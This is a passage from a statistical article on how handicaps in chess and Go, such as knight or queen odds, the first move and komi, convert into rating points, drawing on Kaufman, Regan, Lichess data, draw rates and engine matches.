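Kaufman's estimates also seem to have dropped by about a quarter since 2008, though most of this is probably due to the rating scale. The value of a knight went from 600 points to 442 for a receiver rated 1800, and from 400 to 307 for a giver rated 1800. If the 1800 student of 2008 would have a Chess.com rating of 2000, the table gives 570 points, close to the original 600. For a 1400 player, the same 200-point adjustment gives 349 points, compared with the original 400.

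The estimates for queen odds are harder to reconcile. With the same 200-point adjustment, the calculation behind the 2024 table matches a 2400 player giving queen odds with an opponent rated about 1220. In 2019, Kaufman put that opponent at 1000, based on his own experience.

### Giving odds as Magnus Carlsen

Kaufman also listed fair handicaps for rapid games against Magnus Carlsen, whose rating he rounded to 2900. Because Carlsen always gives the handicap, the list shows how the value of an extra pawn changes as the receiver gets weaker.

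| Receiver | Handicap | Size in pawns | Points per pawn added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2400 | Pawn and two moves | 1.59 | 314 |
| 2000 | Rook | 3.70 | 190 |
| 1600 | Rook and knight | 6.59 | 138 |
| 1400 | Queen and move | 8.20 | 124 |
| 1000 | Queen and two knights | about 13.6 | 74 |

The first row starts from an even game at 2900. The size in the last row is the sum of Kaufman's evaluations for a queen and for two knights. In "pawn and two moves", the giver plays Black without the f-pawn, and the receiver makes two moves before Black moves.

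In Kaufman's list, an extra pawn of handicap offsets 314 rating points between 2900 and 2400 but only 74 between 1400 and 1000. This agrees with the model in which the weaker player's errors account for most of the noise. Single steps in the list are less regular. The first step, from 2900 to 2600 for the f-pawn alone, works out to 423 points per pawn, and the next, to pawn and move, to only 204. Kaufman rounded the ratings to the nearest hundred, so small differences mean little. The list may also come from Labelle's curve, since the calculation behind the larger table gives 2176 for a knight and 2024 for a rook, which round to Kaufman's 2200 and 2000.

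Later in 2024, Kaufman described a different pattern for the strongest players in *ideas for odd humans championship against engines*, a discussion Blass started. He estimated that a pawn is worth at most about 260 rating points, in slow games at the highest possible level. He derived this from an advantage on the border between a draw and a win, which is worth 191 points and which he takes to be 0.7 to 0.75 pawns. A knight counts as 3.5 pawns, less a quarter of a pawn because the giver moves first, so knight odds are worth 845 points. Rook odds are worth 1,235 points and queen odds 2,405.

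Labelle's curve passes this supposed maximum at a rating of about 2330, and Kaufman's 2008 figure of 1,000 points for a knight also exceeds it. The calculation of the maximum assumes that each additional pawn is worth as much as the first. In the model with a draw margin, a handicap large enough to win keeps gaining value as errors become smaller, so there is no fixed maximum.

### Time limits

Players make more mistakes when they have less time, so a fixed handicap should cancel fewer rating points in fast games. Kaufman estimates that the same two players need about twice as large a handicap in three-minute blitz as in a slow classical game. On Labelle's curve, a 707-point drop in rating halves a pawn's value. Comparing blitz games at one skill level with classical games at another could therefore hide or exaggerate the effect of skill.

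Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) supports the direction of this effect. An engine playing without a rook had a performance rating of 2909 in 59 blitz games against top grandmasters and 2321 in 31 classical games against weaker opponents. The difference is about 600 points, whereas human blitz and classical play are usually estimated to differ in quality by about 500. With so few games and such different opponents, the extra 100 points could easily be chance.

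Kaufman says that people rarely play odds games with two hours on the clock, and his own estimates come from rapid or untimed games. His estimates therefore probably understate how much a knight is worth in a serious tournament.

### Matches between humans

In 2001, Kasparov played four slow games against Terence Chapman, a London businessman of about master strength, and started each one without two of his pawns, removing different pawns each time. Kasparov won two, drew one and lost one. Kaufman counts the handicap as only about one and a half pawns, because a pawn on the edge of the board is worth less.

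Kasparov's score of 62.5% corresponds to an advantage of 89 rating points after the handicap, but the standard error for four games with these results is about 21 percentage points. One standard error either way gives a range from 58 points in Chapman's favour to 278 in Kasparov's. The match shows that two pawns did not outweigh the difference in strength by much, if at all, but four games are too few to give a useful value for a pawn.

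Carlsen and the French grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave later played blitz matches at odds against the International Master Lawrence Trent. Kaufman did not have the details, but he recalls that Carlsen won when giving two pawns and lost when giving a rook, so a knight might have been fair.

Bobby Fischer gave the American master Asa Hoffmann pawn and move, then pawn and two moves, then pawn and three moves. According to The Chess Variant Pages' *Pawn and Move*, he could also give pawn and move to some American grandmasters, but only in five-minute games. Raising the odds until the games are even is a reasonable way to find a break-even handicap, but calculating its rating value would require the scores and both players' blitz strength, which these accounts do not include.

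Engines have played more odds matches against strong humans, but each match was short. In *Some handicap results and conclusions*, Kaufman compared his scale of handicaps with 20 such matches and called the error margins "huge".

### Nineteenth-century odds classes

Kaufman reconstructs the nineteenth-century odds classes, from smallest to largest, as draw odds, a pawn, pawn and move, pawn and two moves, a knight, and a rook. For larger handicaps, the sequence could start again with the rook already missing. Fifteen percent of the surviving games of Paul Morphy, the strongest player of the 1850s, are odds games.

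These classes ranked players but didn't show how many rating points separated them. A "knight player" was weaker than a "pawn and move player", but measuring the gap would require results from even games between the two classes. The system also measured everyone against masters, so it doesn't show what a knight was worth between two amateurs.

The piece values that beginners still learn were once used to set odds. Chess Notes' *The Value of the Chess Pieces* quotes an 1837 book, according to which such values served only to regulate the odds at the start of a game, since a piece's value during play depends on the position. The book values a knight at slightly more than three pawns and does not adjust for the players' skill.

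Betting odds offer one possible link between material handicaps and ratings. The Chess Variant Pages describes a nineteenth-century book, whose title the writer could not remember, that equated pawn and move with money odds of 2 to 1 and a knight with 5 to 1. By the Elo formula, a player who wins twice as often as the opponent is about 120 points stronger, and one who wins five times as often is 280 points stronger. On Labelle's curve, three pawns, the usual value of a knight, are worth 280 points at a rating of about 1280, so the betting odds would make sense for weak club players. The same passage equates pawn and move with draw odds, although Kaufman ranks draw odds below even a single pawn.

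Another weakness of the match results is that players of the time did not always use their advantage well. In 1846, Howard Staunton gave Daniel Harrwitz pawn and two moves and won that part of their match by 4 to 3. Harrwitz used the two free moves to advance both centre pawns, as nearly everyone did. Kaufman's analysis shows that moving one pawn and then a knight wins a second pawn against the usual reply. Even strong players therefore gained less from the handicap than they could have.

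Kaufman has suggested that odds games declined partly because the standard of play rose until strong players could no longer reasonably give each other pieces. This is consistent with a piece being worth more rating points at higher skill levels. Chess clocks are another possible explanation, because they let players give time odds instead and keep the normal starting position.

### How many games would be enough?

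Arpad Elo thought that only experiments could establish what rating gap justifies a given handicap. In a section added to the 1986 edition of *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (Elo, 1978), he wrote that theory does not provide this figure. He proposed matches between equally rated players, first on level terms and then with each giving odds in turn, and matches between players of different ratings, with and without odds. Each match would need at least 30 games.

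Even 30 games are too few to measure a trend well. If about a third of games are drawn and the score is near 50%, the standard error after 30 games is 7 or 8 percentage points, or roughly 50 rating points. In Kaufman's 2024 table, a knight is worth 259 points when a 1600 player gives it and 363 when a 2000 player does. It would take about 60 games at each level for this 104-point difference to reach two standard errors, even if everyone's rating were exactly right. Instead of a material handicap, Elo suggested giving the weaker player extra game points at the end of a match, which can be calculated from the rating gap alone.

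A teacher's experience is more useful for judging the direction of the trend. If a knight were worth 600 rating points at every level, an 1100 player who gave knight odds to a 900 player would score only about 9%, but Kaufman expects an even game. Someone who has played and watched many odds games is unlikely to mistake a 9% score for an even one, so the claim that a knight is worth much less to weak players is credible even without recorded scores.

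Memory is a much poorer guide to how fast a handicap's rating value increases with skill. Kaufman's squared rule from 2019 and his 2008 estimates differ by 75 points at an average rating of 1000, which changes the expected result of a knight-odds game by about 11 percentage points. Few teachers would notice that difference without recording results, particularly with students who improve from month to month.

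## Chess game records: how often players of each rating win from the same advantage

Chess databases hold hundreds of millions of ordinary games, and in most of them one player gets ahead at some point. Researchers can use these games to compare how players of different ratings score from the same advantage, with far more data than odds matches provide.

A player who is three or more pawns ahead by engine evaluation scores better the higher both players are rated. With an advantage of about one pawn, the differences between rating levels are much smaller, and some studies find hardly any. These results are harder to convert into a rating value for a handicap, because players in ordinary games earn their advantages instead of receiving them before the first move.

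### The curve for players rated 2000

Regan (2016), in *Magnus and the Turkey Grinder*, collected all available games from 2006 to 2015, at standard time limits, in which both players were within 10 points of 2000. The engine Stockfish 7 evaluated more than 100,000 positions from these games. Regan sorted the positions by evaluation, grouped neighbouring ones, and calculated the average score of the players who had each evaluation. The averages lie almost exactly on a logistic curve:

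f(x) = A + (1 − 2A) / (1 + e^(−Bx))

Here x is the player's advantage in pawns, and B sets how steeply the score rises as that advantage grows. A is the score players get from hopeless positions, and players with completely won positions score 1 − A. If A were zero, this would be the Elo curve with pawns in place of rating points.

At a rating of 2000, B is 0.8921. Regan's course notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (University at Buffalo, 2025), give A as about 0.025. The curve then gives the following values.

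| Advantage in pawns | Expected score | Rating value between equals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.9% | 146 |
| 3 | 91.4% | 410 |
| 5 | 96.4% | 572 |
| 9 | 97.5% | 634 |

In *Sliding-Scale Problems*, Regan rounds the first row to 150 points, which means that an extra pawn is as good as 150 more rating points for players rated near 2000.

The floor caps the last column at 636 points, because players at this level score only 97.5% from completely won positions. The missing 2.5% could come from losing about one game in 40, drawing about one in 20, or a mix of the two. An extra queen is worth only about 60 points more than an extra rook here, although Labelle's curve would value nine pawns at about 1,700 points for the same players. Curves of this kind are useful for estimating the rating value of a pawn or a knight, but not that of a queen.

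The fit is less precise than it looks. The course notes report an R² above 0.9999999 but also warn that the calculation treats positions from the same game as independent. A player who wins a pawn on move 20 and the game on move 60 adds dozens of positions, all with the same result. Regan's full collection, described in *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016), has 2.9 million positions from 48,416 games, or about 60 per game. At that rate, 100,000 positions come from roughly 1,650 games.

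*Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) cautiously treats all of a player's positions in a game as one observation. Counted this way, a sample of 41,000 positions is equivalent to about 1,200 games and has a margin of error of around three percentage points. Near a score of 70%, that margin corresponds to about 25 rating points. The curve's shape is therefore well established, but its height at any one evaluation is less certain.

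### Does the curve get steeper with rating?

In *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), Regan wrote that the curve flattens only a little when both players are weaker, whereas a rating gap between the players shifts it strongly sideways. In 2018, he instead made the change in slope his main theme. He wrote that an extra pawn matters little to a novice but would nearly decide a game between Magnus Carlsen and a challenger for the world title. He published a number for the slope only at the 2000 level, and presented B and A for the other rating levels as graphs. It is clear, however, that weaker players have a flatter curve and more often fail to win from winning positions.

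His later work supports the second description. The 2025 notes call the changing slope a "nasty problem" for his statistical model of chess players. According to the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 5A*, the model now uses a separate curve for each rating level to convert evaluations into scores.

Draws probably explain part of the difference between the two descriptions. A one-pawn lead is often too small to beat good defence, so stronger players who have it may lose less often without winning much more often. Under the noise model, the rating value of such a lead levels off while the ratio of wins to losses keeps rising. Regan's data show this pattern, since the slope changed even more with rating when he removed drawn games.

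Games between engines are an extreme case. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) reports that a player who is at least one pawn ahead after 20 moves each goes on to win about 71% of the time in human games and 59% in engine games. These figures count only wins, so engines may not score worse from such positions once draws are included. Depending on how many of the remaining games were drawn, the engines' score could be anywhere from 59% to 79.5%, and the humans' from 71% to 85.5%. The human leads are probably also larger on average, since "at least one pawn" includes positions where someone has lost a queen.

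Players' average errors suggest that the rating value of an advantage rises considerably with skill. In *When Data Serves Turkey*, Regan measured how much evaluation players lose per move at 36 rating levels. The loss falls in almost a straight line as rating rises and would reach zero at about 3200. On that line, a 1400 player loses three times as much per move as a 2600 player. After Regan corrected for the larger errors people make in unbalanced positions, the line reached zero near 3400, and the ratio fell to 2.5. If the noise in a whole game shrinks by a similar factor, a large advantage should be worth two or three times as many rating points at 2600 as at 1400.

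The slope does not change perfectly smoothly with rating. Regan repeated the analysis with another engine, Komodo 10, and for the same positions its slope was about 5% steeper than Stockfish's at 2000 but flatter at 1750. He then pooled the data into six broad rating groups. The group from 2200 to 2350 had more than 500,000 positions and fitted a logistic curve almost perfectly, but its slope was far from the trend across the six groups with both engines. Regan had no explanation for this.

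### A pawn means different things to different engines

Engines differ in how many centipawns they assign to the same advantage. Regan and colleagues used four engines to analyse 10,317 tournament games from 2010 to 2012, mostly between masters and grandmasters. A 150-point rating advantage made up for a deficit of slightly more than one pawn with Stockfish's evaluations, but only 0.60 to 0.70 pawns with those of the other three engines. A pawn was therefore worth a little under 150 rating points on Stockfish's scale and 214 to 250 on the others.

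That range is wider than many of the differences between rating levels. A trend found with a single version of one engine can still be informative, but when studies use different engines, the differences between their results may be due entirely to the engines.

The evaluation also leaves out how hard a position is to play. In the endgame of king and rook against king, rook and bishop, an engine may give 0.00 after every sensible move, while the defender is often one mistake from losing. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) tested whether people score evenly from equal positions, using 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 put within a tenth of a pawn of equality. Lichess players had reached these positions a total of 16 million times in a month. After Park adjusted for ratings and time limits, the typical position still favoured one side by about two percentage points, or 12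 rating points. The same positions favoured the same side in games from a separate group of accounts and from eight months later.

Park studied only positions close to equality, so his result doesn't show how much positions at +1.00 differ in practical value. If they do differ, this could distort comparisons between rating levels. For example, beginners might usually reach +1.00 by capturing a loose pawn and masters by gaining a lasting positional advantage. Their scores would then reflect the kind of position as well as their skill.

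### Online games from 1200 to 2400

Lichess publishes its games, many with engine evaluations. *How Lost is a Losing Position?*, a Lichess blog post, used these games to compare rating levels. Each sample had 1,000 games with three minutes per player and no added time per move, and both players were within 150 points of the sample's average rating. The logistic curves fitted to the samples were steeper for those with higher average ratings.

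At −1, the expected score hardly depended on rating. At −3, stronger players were noticeably better at winning such positions, and from −5 onward they were much better. Even at −9, the chance that the winning side would fail to win differed between rating levels by up to 10 percentage points.

Using percentages partly explains why there is no difference at −1. A single number sets the steepness of a logistic curve with no floor, so if the curve is 50% steeper for strong players, every advantage, even one pawn, is worth 50% more rating points to them. The following example uses invented slopes.

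| Advantage in pawns | Weaker players (B = 0.4) | Stronger players (B = 0.6) | Difference in score | Rating values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.9% | 64.6% | 4.7 points | 69 and 104 |
| 3 | 76.9% | 85.8% | 8.9 points | 208 and 313 |

A difference of 4.7 percentage points is easy to overlook on a graph, particularly with only 1,000 games in each sample. A pawn is worth so few rating points in blitz that even a large proportional change in its value is hard to see, so the Lichess results near −1 don't show that the value is constant.

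jk_182, in *How Opening Advantages Translate into Results in Online Games*, used a different starting point, the evaluation at move 10. The study covers Lichess ratings of 1200, 1600, 2000, 2200 and 2400 and six time limits, with 3,000 games for each combination. Fixing the move number removes one difficulty, because all players then have most of the game ahead of them.

In one-minute games, 1200 players who were six pawns ahead at move 10, an advantage of roughly two minor pieces, scored only about 60%, which is worth 70 rating points. Scores rose much more steeply with the size of the advantage at 1600. At 2000, they began to level off for large advantages because players were already winning most of those games. At 2400, the score from the largest advantages in one-minute games was similar to the score in three- and five-minute games without added time, where it levelled off at 85% to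 90%, worth about 300 to 380 points.

A large lead in one-minute chess was therefore worth over four times as many rating points at 2400 as at 1200. Labelle's curve predicts a factor of 3.2 over the same range. The agreement is only rough because players rated 2400 are seldom completely lost by move 10, so the top of their curve is based on few games. But the difference between 60% and 85% is large enough that the direction of the effect is hard to dispute.

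In these studies, scores from the same advantage don't rise steadily with each step up in rating. In three- and five-minute games without added time, the scores of 2400 players stopped rising at a smaller advantage than those of 2200 players. Many such games end when someone runs out of time, which can happen even to a player who is a rook ahead.

### Why an advantage is harder for weaker players to use

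Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, offers a model of why the same evaluation is worth less to a weak player. An engine's evaluation assumes that both sides will continue with the best moves. Barthelemy assumes that a player chooses between the two best moves, and that the chance of finding the better one is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ is the difference in evaluation between the two moves and Δ₀ is the smallest difference that the player can reliably notice. He sets Δ₀ at 100 centipawns for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts.

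If the best move is one pawn better than the second best, a beginner finds it 73% of the time, an intermediate player 88%, and an expert almost always. If a winning plan requires four such moves in a row, the beginner completes it 29% of the time and the intermediate player 60%.

Barthelemy applied the model to about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship. For experts, the best line of play was usually hard to find only when the evaluation was within a pawn of equality. For beginners and intermediate players, it remained hard to find when either side was ahead by up to about four pawns. This fits the Lichess results, in which rating matters most in positions that strong players consider easily won.

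The skill levels in this calculation are assumptions, and the positions all come from games between elite players. Beginners more often reach positions where the winning move is to capture an undefended piece. The model therefore shows how conversion could depend on skill, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

### Grandmasters in classical games

jk_182 also measured how grandmasters score at classical time limits. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* starts with about 4,500 recent games and uses those with at least one player above 2500 and a rating difference under 50 points. Lichess converts evaluations into winning chances with a logistic curve based on its players rated about 2300. The grandmasters' curve is about twice as steep, with a slope of 0.7545 per pawn compared with 0.3682 for the Lichess curve.

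| Advantage in pawns | Lichess players near 2300 | Grandmasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% (64 points) | 68% (131 points) |
| 3 | 75% (192 points) | 91% (393 points) |

Grandmasters actually score somewhat lower at +3 than the table shows. jk_182 found that the logistic curve overestimates their results from advantages of three pawns or more, and that a curve that rises more slowly towards 100% fits better.

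The steeper curve can't be attributed to higher skill alone, because the grandmasters had hours for their games, whereas most games on Lichess are much faster. Kaufman estimates that players need twice as large a handicap in three-minute blitz as in classical chess, which would be enough to account for the whole difference. The two groups also differ in skill, since a Lichess rating of 2300 corresponds to a considerably lower FIDE rating, but the comparison can't separate the effect of skill from that of playing time.

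The grandmasters' figure of 131 points for a pawn is slightly lower than the 146 points from Regan's curve for players rated 2000. This may not mean that a pawn loses value between 2000 and 2500, because the two studies used Stockfish versions released years apart, and a change of scale between versions could easily produce such a difference. Draws could also contribute, because grandmasters are better at drawing games when they are a pawn down.

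### Counting pieces instead of evaluating positions

Counting pieces avoids the problem of engine scales. In *How some common material imbalances affect your win-rate*, Buffett searched 100 million Lichess games for common imbalances, such as an extra pawn, an extra knight, or a rook for a knight or bishop. Buffett left out the fastest games and compared win rates in rating bands from below 800 to above 2200.

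Buffett found that the advantages, particularly the small ones, were "surprisingly stable" across the rating bands. Having the only pair of bishops made players rated 1200 to 1400 about 4% to 5% more likely to win, roughly the same as for players above 2200. Most imbalances showed some trend with rating, but Buffett had expected a more extreme one, with material mattering much less to weak players.

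The exception was two minor pieces for a rook, a one-point advantage by the beginner's count of 6 against 5. Players rated 1000 to 1200 were about 8% more likely to win with the two pieces, and players above 2200 were 35% more likely. If these figures mean 1.08 and 1.35 wins for every loss, the imbalance is worth 13 rating points to the weaker group and 52 to the stronger one. If they mean win rates of 58% and 85%, excluding draws, the values are 56 and 301 points. Either way, the imbalance is worth about four to five times as much to the stronger players.

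Two minor pieces have to work together to be stronger than a rook, and weak players may not know how to coordinate them. An extra pawn or knight is easier to use, because the player can exchange the other pieces and win a simple endgame. This could explain why the effect of skill varies between advantages of the same nominal size. It would also mean that a single curve based on the size of the advantage in pawns can't describe every handicap.

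Buffett's win rates count only wins, so they can stay the same even when an advantage becomes more valuable, because draws become more common as players get stronger. Glickman isolated the increase in draws in correspondence chess by studying games between players exactly 50 rating points apart, so that only their average strength varied.

For example, suppose that players who are a pawn ahead win 44% of their games at both 1700 and 2300. If they draw 27% of their games at 1700 and 40% at 2300, as Ben-Moshe and Genesove estimated for tournament games, then they lose 29% at 1700 and only 16% at 2300. Their expected scores are 57.5% and 64%, which are worth about 53 and 100 rating points. The pawn's rating value nearly doubles even though the win rate stays the same. Draws are probably less common in online games, so the distortion in Buffett's figures should be smaller, but it would still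 make a trend harder to find.

Pav counted each draw as half a win and accounted for the players' ratings, which makes his piece values more reliable than raw win rates. He used Lichess games from 2013 and 2014 in which each player had at least five minutes and had played at least 50 games in the previous six months, and he excluded games lost on time. He estimated the value of a pawn at 68 points, a knight at 195, a bishop at 214, a rook at 311 and a queen at 650.

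These averages conceal a large change during the game. The table gives his estimates for positions from three stages.

| Stage of the game | Knight | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves 5 to 10 | 97 | 174 | 379 |
| Moves 20 to 25 | 192 | 297 | 640 |
| Moves 40 to 45 | 264 | 422 | 795 |

The players' ratings matter less late in the game, when there are fewer pieces on the board and fewer moves left in which to lose an advantage. In positions from moves 40 to 45, a rating gap had only about 58% of the effect on the result that it had in positions from moves 5 to 10.

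The value of an extra knight in an average middlegame is therefore a poor estimate of the value of knight odds, where the receiver must keep the advantage for the whole game. Comparisons between rating levels are also unreliable if the levels reach their advantages at different stages. If beginners typically won a knight on move 8 and masters on move 30, the knight would be worth more rating points to the masters even if skill had no effect on conversion.

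### How players get ahead

Pav warns that skill affects both the position and the result. A better player is more likely to win an extra piece and to win the game for other reasons. Researchers who ignored this would attribute some of the effect of the player's skill to the extra piece.

Comparing players with equal ratings removes most of this bias, but ratings contain errors. Pav estimates that the error in the gap between two players' ratings has a standard deviation of about 58 points. Two players with identical ratings would then differ in true strength by 46 points on average, and the better one is more likely to be ahead. This hidden difference seems to have little effect in practice, even though it is large compared with the 68 points a pawn is worth. Pav's correction for rating errors changed the knight's value only from 197 points to 195.

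A player may also have given up material on purpose. In a gambit, one side sacrifices a pawn in the opening for faster development, which a piece count records as a disadvantage. Pav's results may reflect this. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that players can't rely on memorised openings, an extra knight between moves 5 and 10 was worth 164 points, compared with 97 in standard chess, and an extra pawn was worth 47, compared with 23. Planned sacrifices would explain the lower values in standard chess, though Pav also suspects that differences in the accuracy of the ratings play a part.

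Engine evaluations account for this kind of compensation, but they don't remove the effect of players' choices. Someone who has studied an opening deeply may play it better than their rating suggests. Park compared each position only with others from the same opening family, but could not rule out that specialists caused the remaining differences. To settle this, researchers would have to assign positions to players at random, as an odds match does.

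These biases could either exaggerate or hide the effect of skill. If stronger players sacrifice material more soundly, a pawn deficit will look less serious at high ratings than it would be as a handicap. But masters rarely fall three pawns behind against an equal opponent by chance. One who does may be ill, tired or in an unfamiliar opening, and may continue to play badly, which would make masters look better at converting large advantages than they are. Pav's single average for all ratings can't show whether a player's absolute skill matters in lopsided positions, but he suggests that it probably does and that a future model should include it.

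### Resignations and the clock

Because players can resign, game records don't show how some lost positions would have ended if played out. Suppose that strong players resign when they are five pawns down, although they would avoid losing 3% of those games by playing on. The recorded conversion rate would then be 100% instead of 97%. If beginners play on until checkmate, the records include all their opponents' mistakes. Earlier resignation by strong players would therefore exaggerate the effect of skill for large advantages, although a player who resigns has judged that the opponent would rarely fail to win.

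Resignation also has the opposite effect on the positions that remain, because players who keep playing when nine pawns down often have a specific reason to hope, such as a trap or an opponent with only seconds left. According to *How Lost is a Losing Position?*, positions at −9 tend to get even worse within seconds. Difficult positions that stay near −9 for longer would then count more often in the statistics.

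The time limit affects all the online results. *How Lost is a Losing Position?* also compared eight time limits, from one minute per player to ten minutes with five seconds added per move. The curve was flattest in one-minute games, where players with lost positions often recovered. It was steeper in blitz, but adding more time beyond that made little difference. In a league with 45 minutes per player and 45 seconds added per move, players still scored about 25% when down by the equivalent of a knight and 20% when down by five pawns.

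These scores correspond to 191 and 241 rating points, far less than the 410 and 572 from Regan's curve for players rated 2000. Differences in skill and in the engines used for the analysis may explain much of the gap. The league results also show that a slow time limit alone does not make players convert advantages as well as strong tournament players do.

The mix of time limits can create or hide a trend with rating. If stronger players choose faster games, the extra mistakes they make under time pressure will partly cancel their greater skill. In jk_182's data, adding a few seconds per move made no clear difference below 2200, except in the fastest games, where it helped. At 2200, scores from the same advantage were visibly higher with added time, and at 2400 players converted leads of one to four pawns much more easily in five-minute games with three seconds added per move. A study that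 pooled all these games would understate how well the strongest players convert when they have time to think.

### Small percentages, large rating differences

A rise in score from 50% to 60% corresponds to 70 rating points, but a rise from 88% to 98% corresponds to 330. The differences of up to 10 percentage points at −9 in the three-minute Lichess games could therefore correspond to several hundred rating points, depending on the scores being compared.

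A rise of three percentage points in score can raise a rook's rating value by about a third. Suppose that one group of players scores 95% with an extra rook and a stronger group scores 98%. The rook is worth 512 rating points to the first group and 676 to the second.

This makes it hard to test claims that advantages are "stable" across ratings. With 1,000 independent games in each group and few draws, the standard error of a score near 95% is about 0.7 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 95% from 98%. But in a sample of 1,000 ordinary games, a player gets an extra rook in only some of them, and in even fewer does the opponent have no compensation. With 100 usable games per group, the standard error is about two points, and the difference between 95% and 98%, or 512 and 676 rating points, could be chance.

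## The first move in chess and komi in Go as small fixed handicaps

Chess tournaments alternate each player's colours as evenly as they can, and Go players usually draw lots for colours in an even game, so who moves first does not depend on who is playing better that day. White's results in chess and Black's in Go therefore measure the value of a small, fixed advantage, and every rated game adds to the data.

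In chess, the first move is worth roughly a third of a pawn. According to ChessBase's *Quantifying complexity in Chess960*, Stockfish 17.1 puts White 0.30 pawns ahead in the standard starting position. In Go, komi offsets the first move, and professionals have played thousands of games at several values of komi, so we can see how each extra point changes the results.

### White's score from club players to grandmasters

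The first three rows of the table use Ben-Moshe and Genesove's estimates of how often White and Black won pre-pandemic games between equally rated players. The last two rows use *Predicting the Outcome of Chess Games*, a Lichess blog post about classical games between players rated above 2500. The post reports that adding 35 points to White's rating fits the results well, and it gives draw rates for two rating levels. The win rates in those two rows are calculated from these figures.

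| Rating of both players | White wins | Draws | Black wins | White's score | Value of the first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 39% | 27% | 34% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 2000 | 38% | 30% | 32% | 53% | 21 |
| 2300 | 34% | 40% | 26% | 54% | 28 |
| 2600 | 25% | 60% | 15% | 55% | 35 |
| 2750 | 22% | 67% | 11% | 55% | 35 |

Ben-Moshe and Genesove round to whole percentages, so the values in the first three rows could be off by three or four rating points, which is less than the rise from 17 to 28. Online amateurs seem to gain even less from moving first. *Do amateur players benefit from playing white?* covers 2.8 million rated classical games on Lichess from April 2017, in which White won 49.7%, drew 4.3% and lost 46.0%. White's score was therefore 51.9%, an advantage of 13 rating points.

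The break-even method shows a smaller rise. Ben-Moshe and Genesove estimate that the game is even when White is rated about 28 points lower at 1700, 27 at 2000 and 33 at 2300. The two methods disagree because rating gaps had less effect than the Elo formula predicts, especially at lower levels. A player rated 100 points above the opponent scored 59.3% at an average rating of 1700 and 61.4% at 2300, instead of the predicted 64%. The shortfall could come from errors in the ratings or from a stretched rating scale. In either case, players with the same rating should be equally strong on average, so the rise from 17 to 28 points is the safer estimate.

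*1.e4* (Wilson, 2014) compared White's performance rating with the players' average rating in master games. The first move was worth 38 rating points when both players were rated at least 2200 and about 45 when both were rated at least 2600. At 2700 and above, it was worth 44 points if White opened with the king's pawn and 39 with the queen's pawn. Because the groups overlap (a game between two 2600 players also counts in the 2200 group), the true differences between levels are probably larger.

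Wilson attributes the rise to fewer random blunders, and the fall at the top to Black's ability to hold a draw. The fall is too small to be sure of, since the standard error would be about 3 rating points even with 5,000 games in the top group.

Tables of White's results can be very misleading about the first-move advantage if they don't match players by rating. Olson (2014), in *Chess tournament games and Elo ratings*, reports that players below 1800 win only 50% of their decisive games as White, compared with an estimated 53% for equal players at 1700. Differences in the opponents' strength may explain the gap. Acher and Esnault (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines*, sorted 4.78 million games by White's rating alone. Players below 2200 lost more often than they won with White because most of their opponents were stronger, while those above 2600 scored about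 67%, mainly because they were better than their opponents.

### More draws, but even fewer losses

White's share of decisive games rises from 53% at a rating of 1700 to 57% at 2300 and about 65% at 2750. If we ignore draws and convert White's win-loss ratio into rating points, the first move is worth 24 points at 1700 and 109 at 2750. With draws included, its value only doubles, from 17 points to 35, so draws offset most of the growth seen in decisive games.

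This is close to what the noise model predicts for a handicap well inside the drawing range. If we set the size of the handicap to match the 17 points at 1700 and calculate the noise at other levels from the draw rates alone, the model gives 24 points at 2300 and about 32 at both 2600 and 2750, compared with 28, 35 and 35 in the table. The model's peak is at a draw rate of 68%, almost exactly the rate at 2750, so elite human players should be near the level where the first move is worth most.

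Ben-Moshe and Genesove found that as draws became more common after the pandemic, White's expected score rose by about 0.4 percentage points, or 3 rating points. The model predicts a rise of the same size for equal players rated 2000, whose draw rate went from 30% to 35%, though a change this small could have other causes.

Strong players also seem better at neutralising White's advantage during the game. *What is the advantage with the white pieces?* tracks White's expected score in two million games as they get longer. In games that reached move 30, White's advantage was nearly gone only in the highest rating band (average ratings from 2231 to 2712). This is weaker evidence than the results of all games, because it leaves out the games White won before move 30.

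### Correspondence games and engines

Glickman estimated that two correspondence chess players rated 2500 draw 95% of their games. Even if White won all the others, White would score only 52.5%, so the first move could be worth at most 17 rating points, about half its value to grandmasters over the board. The same limit applies to top engines that draw 95% of their games. If White won six of every seven decisive games between them, the first move would be worth 12 points.

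So the predicted fall does happen once draws become this common. But these figures are limits calculated from draw rates, and they don't show where the decline begins between 2750 and the top engines.

One engine match fits the model poorly. In late 2017, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and 25 of its wins came with White. It scored 75% with White and 53% with Black, which correspond to leads of 191 and 21 rating points. Half the difference, 85 points, is the value of the first move in that match, more than twice the highest value in the table. AlphaZero played only 50 games with each colour, but the standard error is about 17 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the high value. AlphaZero's greater strength could explain part of it, because in the model extra skill brings a player closer to the edge of the drawing range, where a small advantage matters more.

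Most engine tests can't help settle the question, because testers start games from selected openings to avoid too many draws.

### How komi changes professional results

Professional Go avoids this problem because it has almost no draws. Three collections show how often Black won at different values of komi. The Go4Go figures come from macelee, in *komi statistics*. Contributors to *Statistically derived komidashi?* (2014), a forum discussion started by magic, posted the results from the Nihon Ki-in, a Japanese professional organisation, and from the GoGoD game collection.

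| Collection | Komi 5.5 | Komi 6.5 | Komi 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go4Go | 52.96% (11,256 games) | 50.58% (24,728) | 47.48% (15,010) |
| Nihon Ki-in | 52.4% (10,054) | 50.59% (19,702) | – |
| GoGoD | – | 50.2% (almost 19,000) | 47.7% (9,340) |

Each extra point of komi lowers Black's chance of winning by 1.8 to 3.1 percentage points. In another forum thread, Yakago's *What about the komi discussion, now that KataGo is coming*, Bill Spight recalled a similar effect of less than 3% per point in about 2,800 Japanese professional games from the 1970s.

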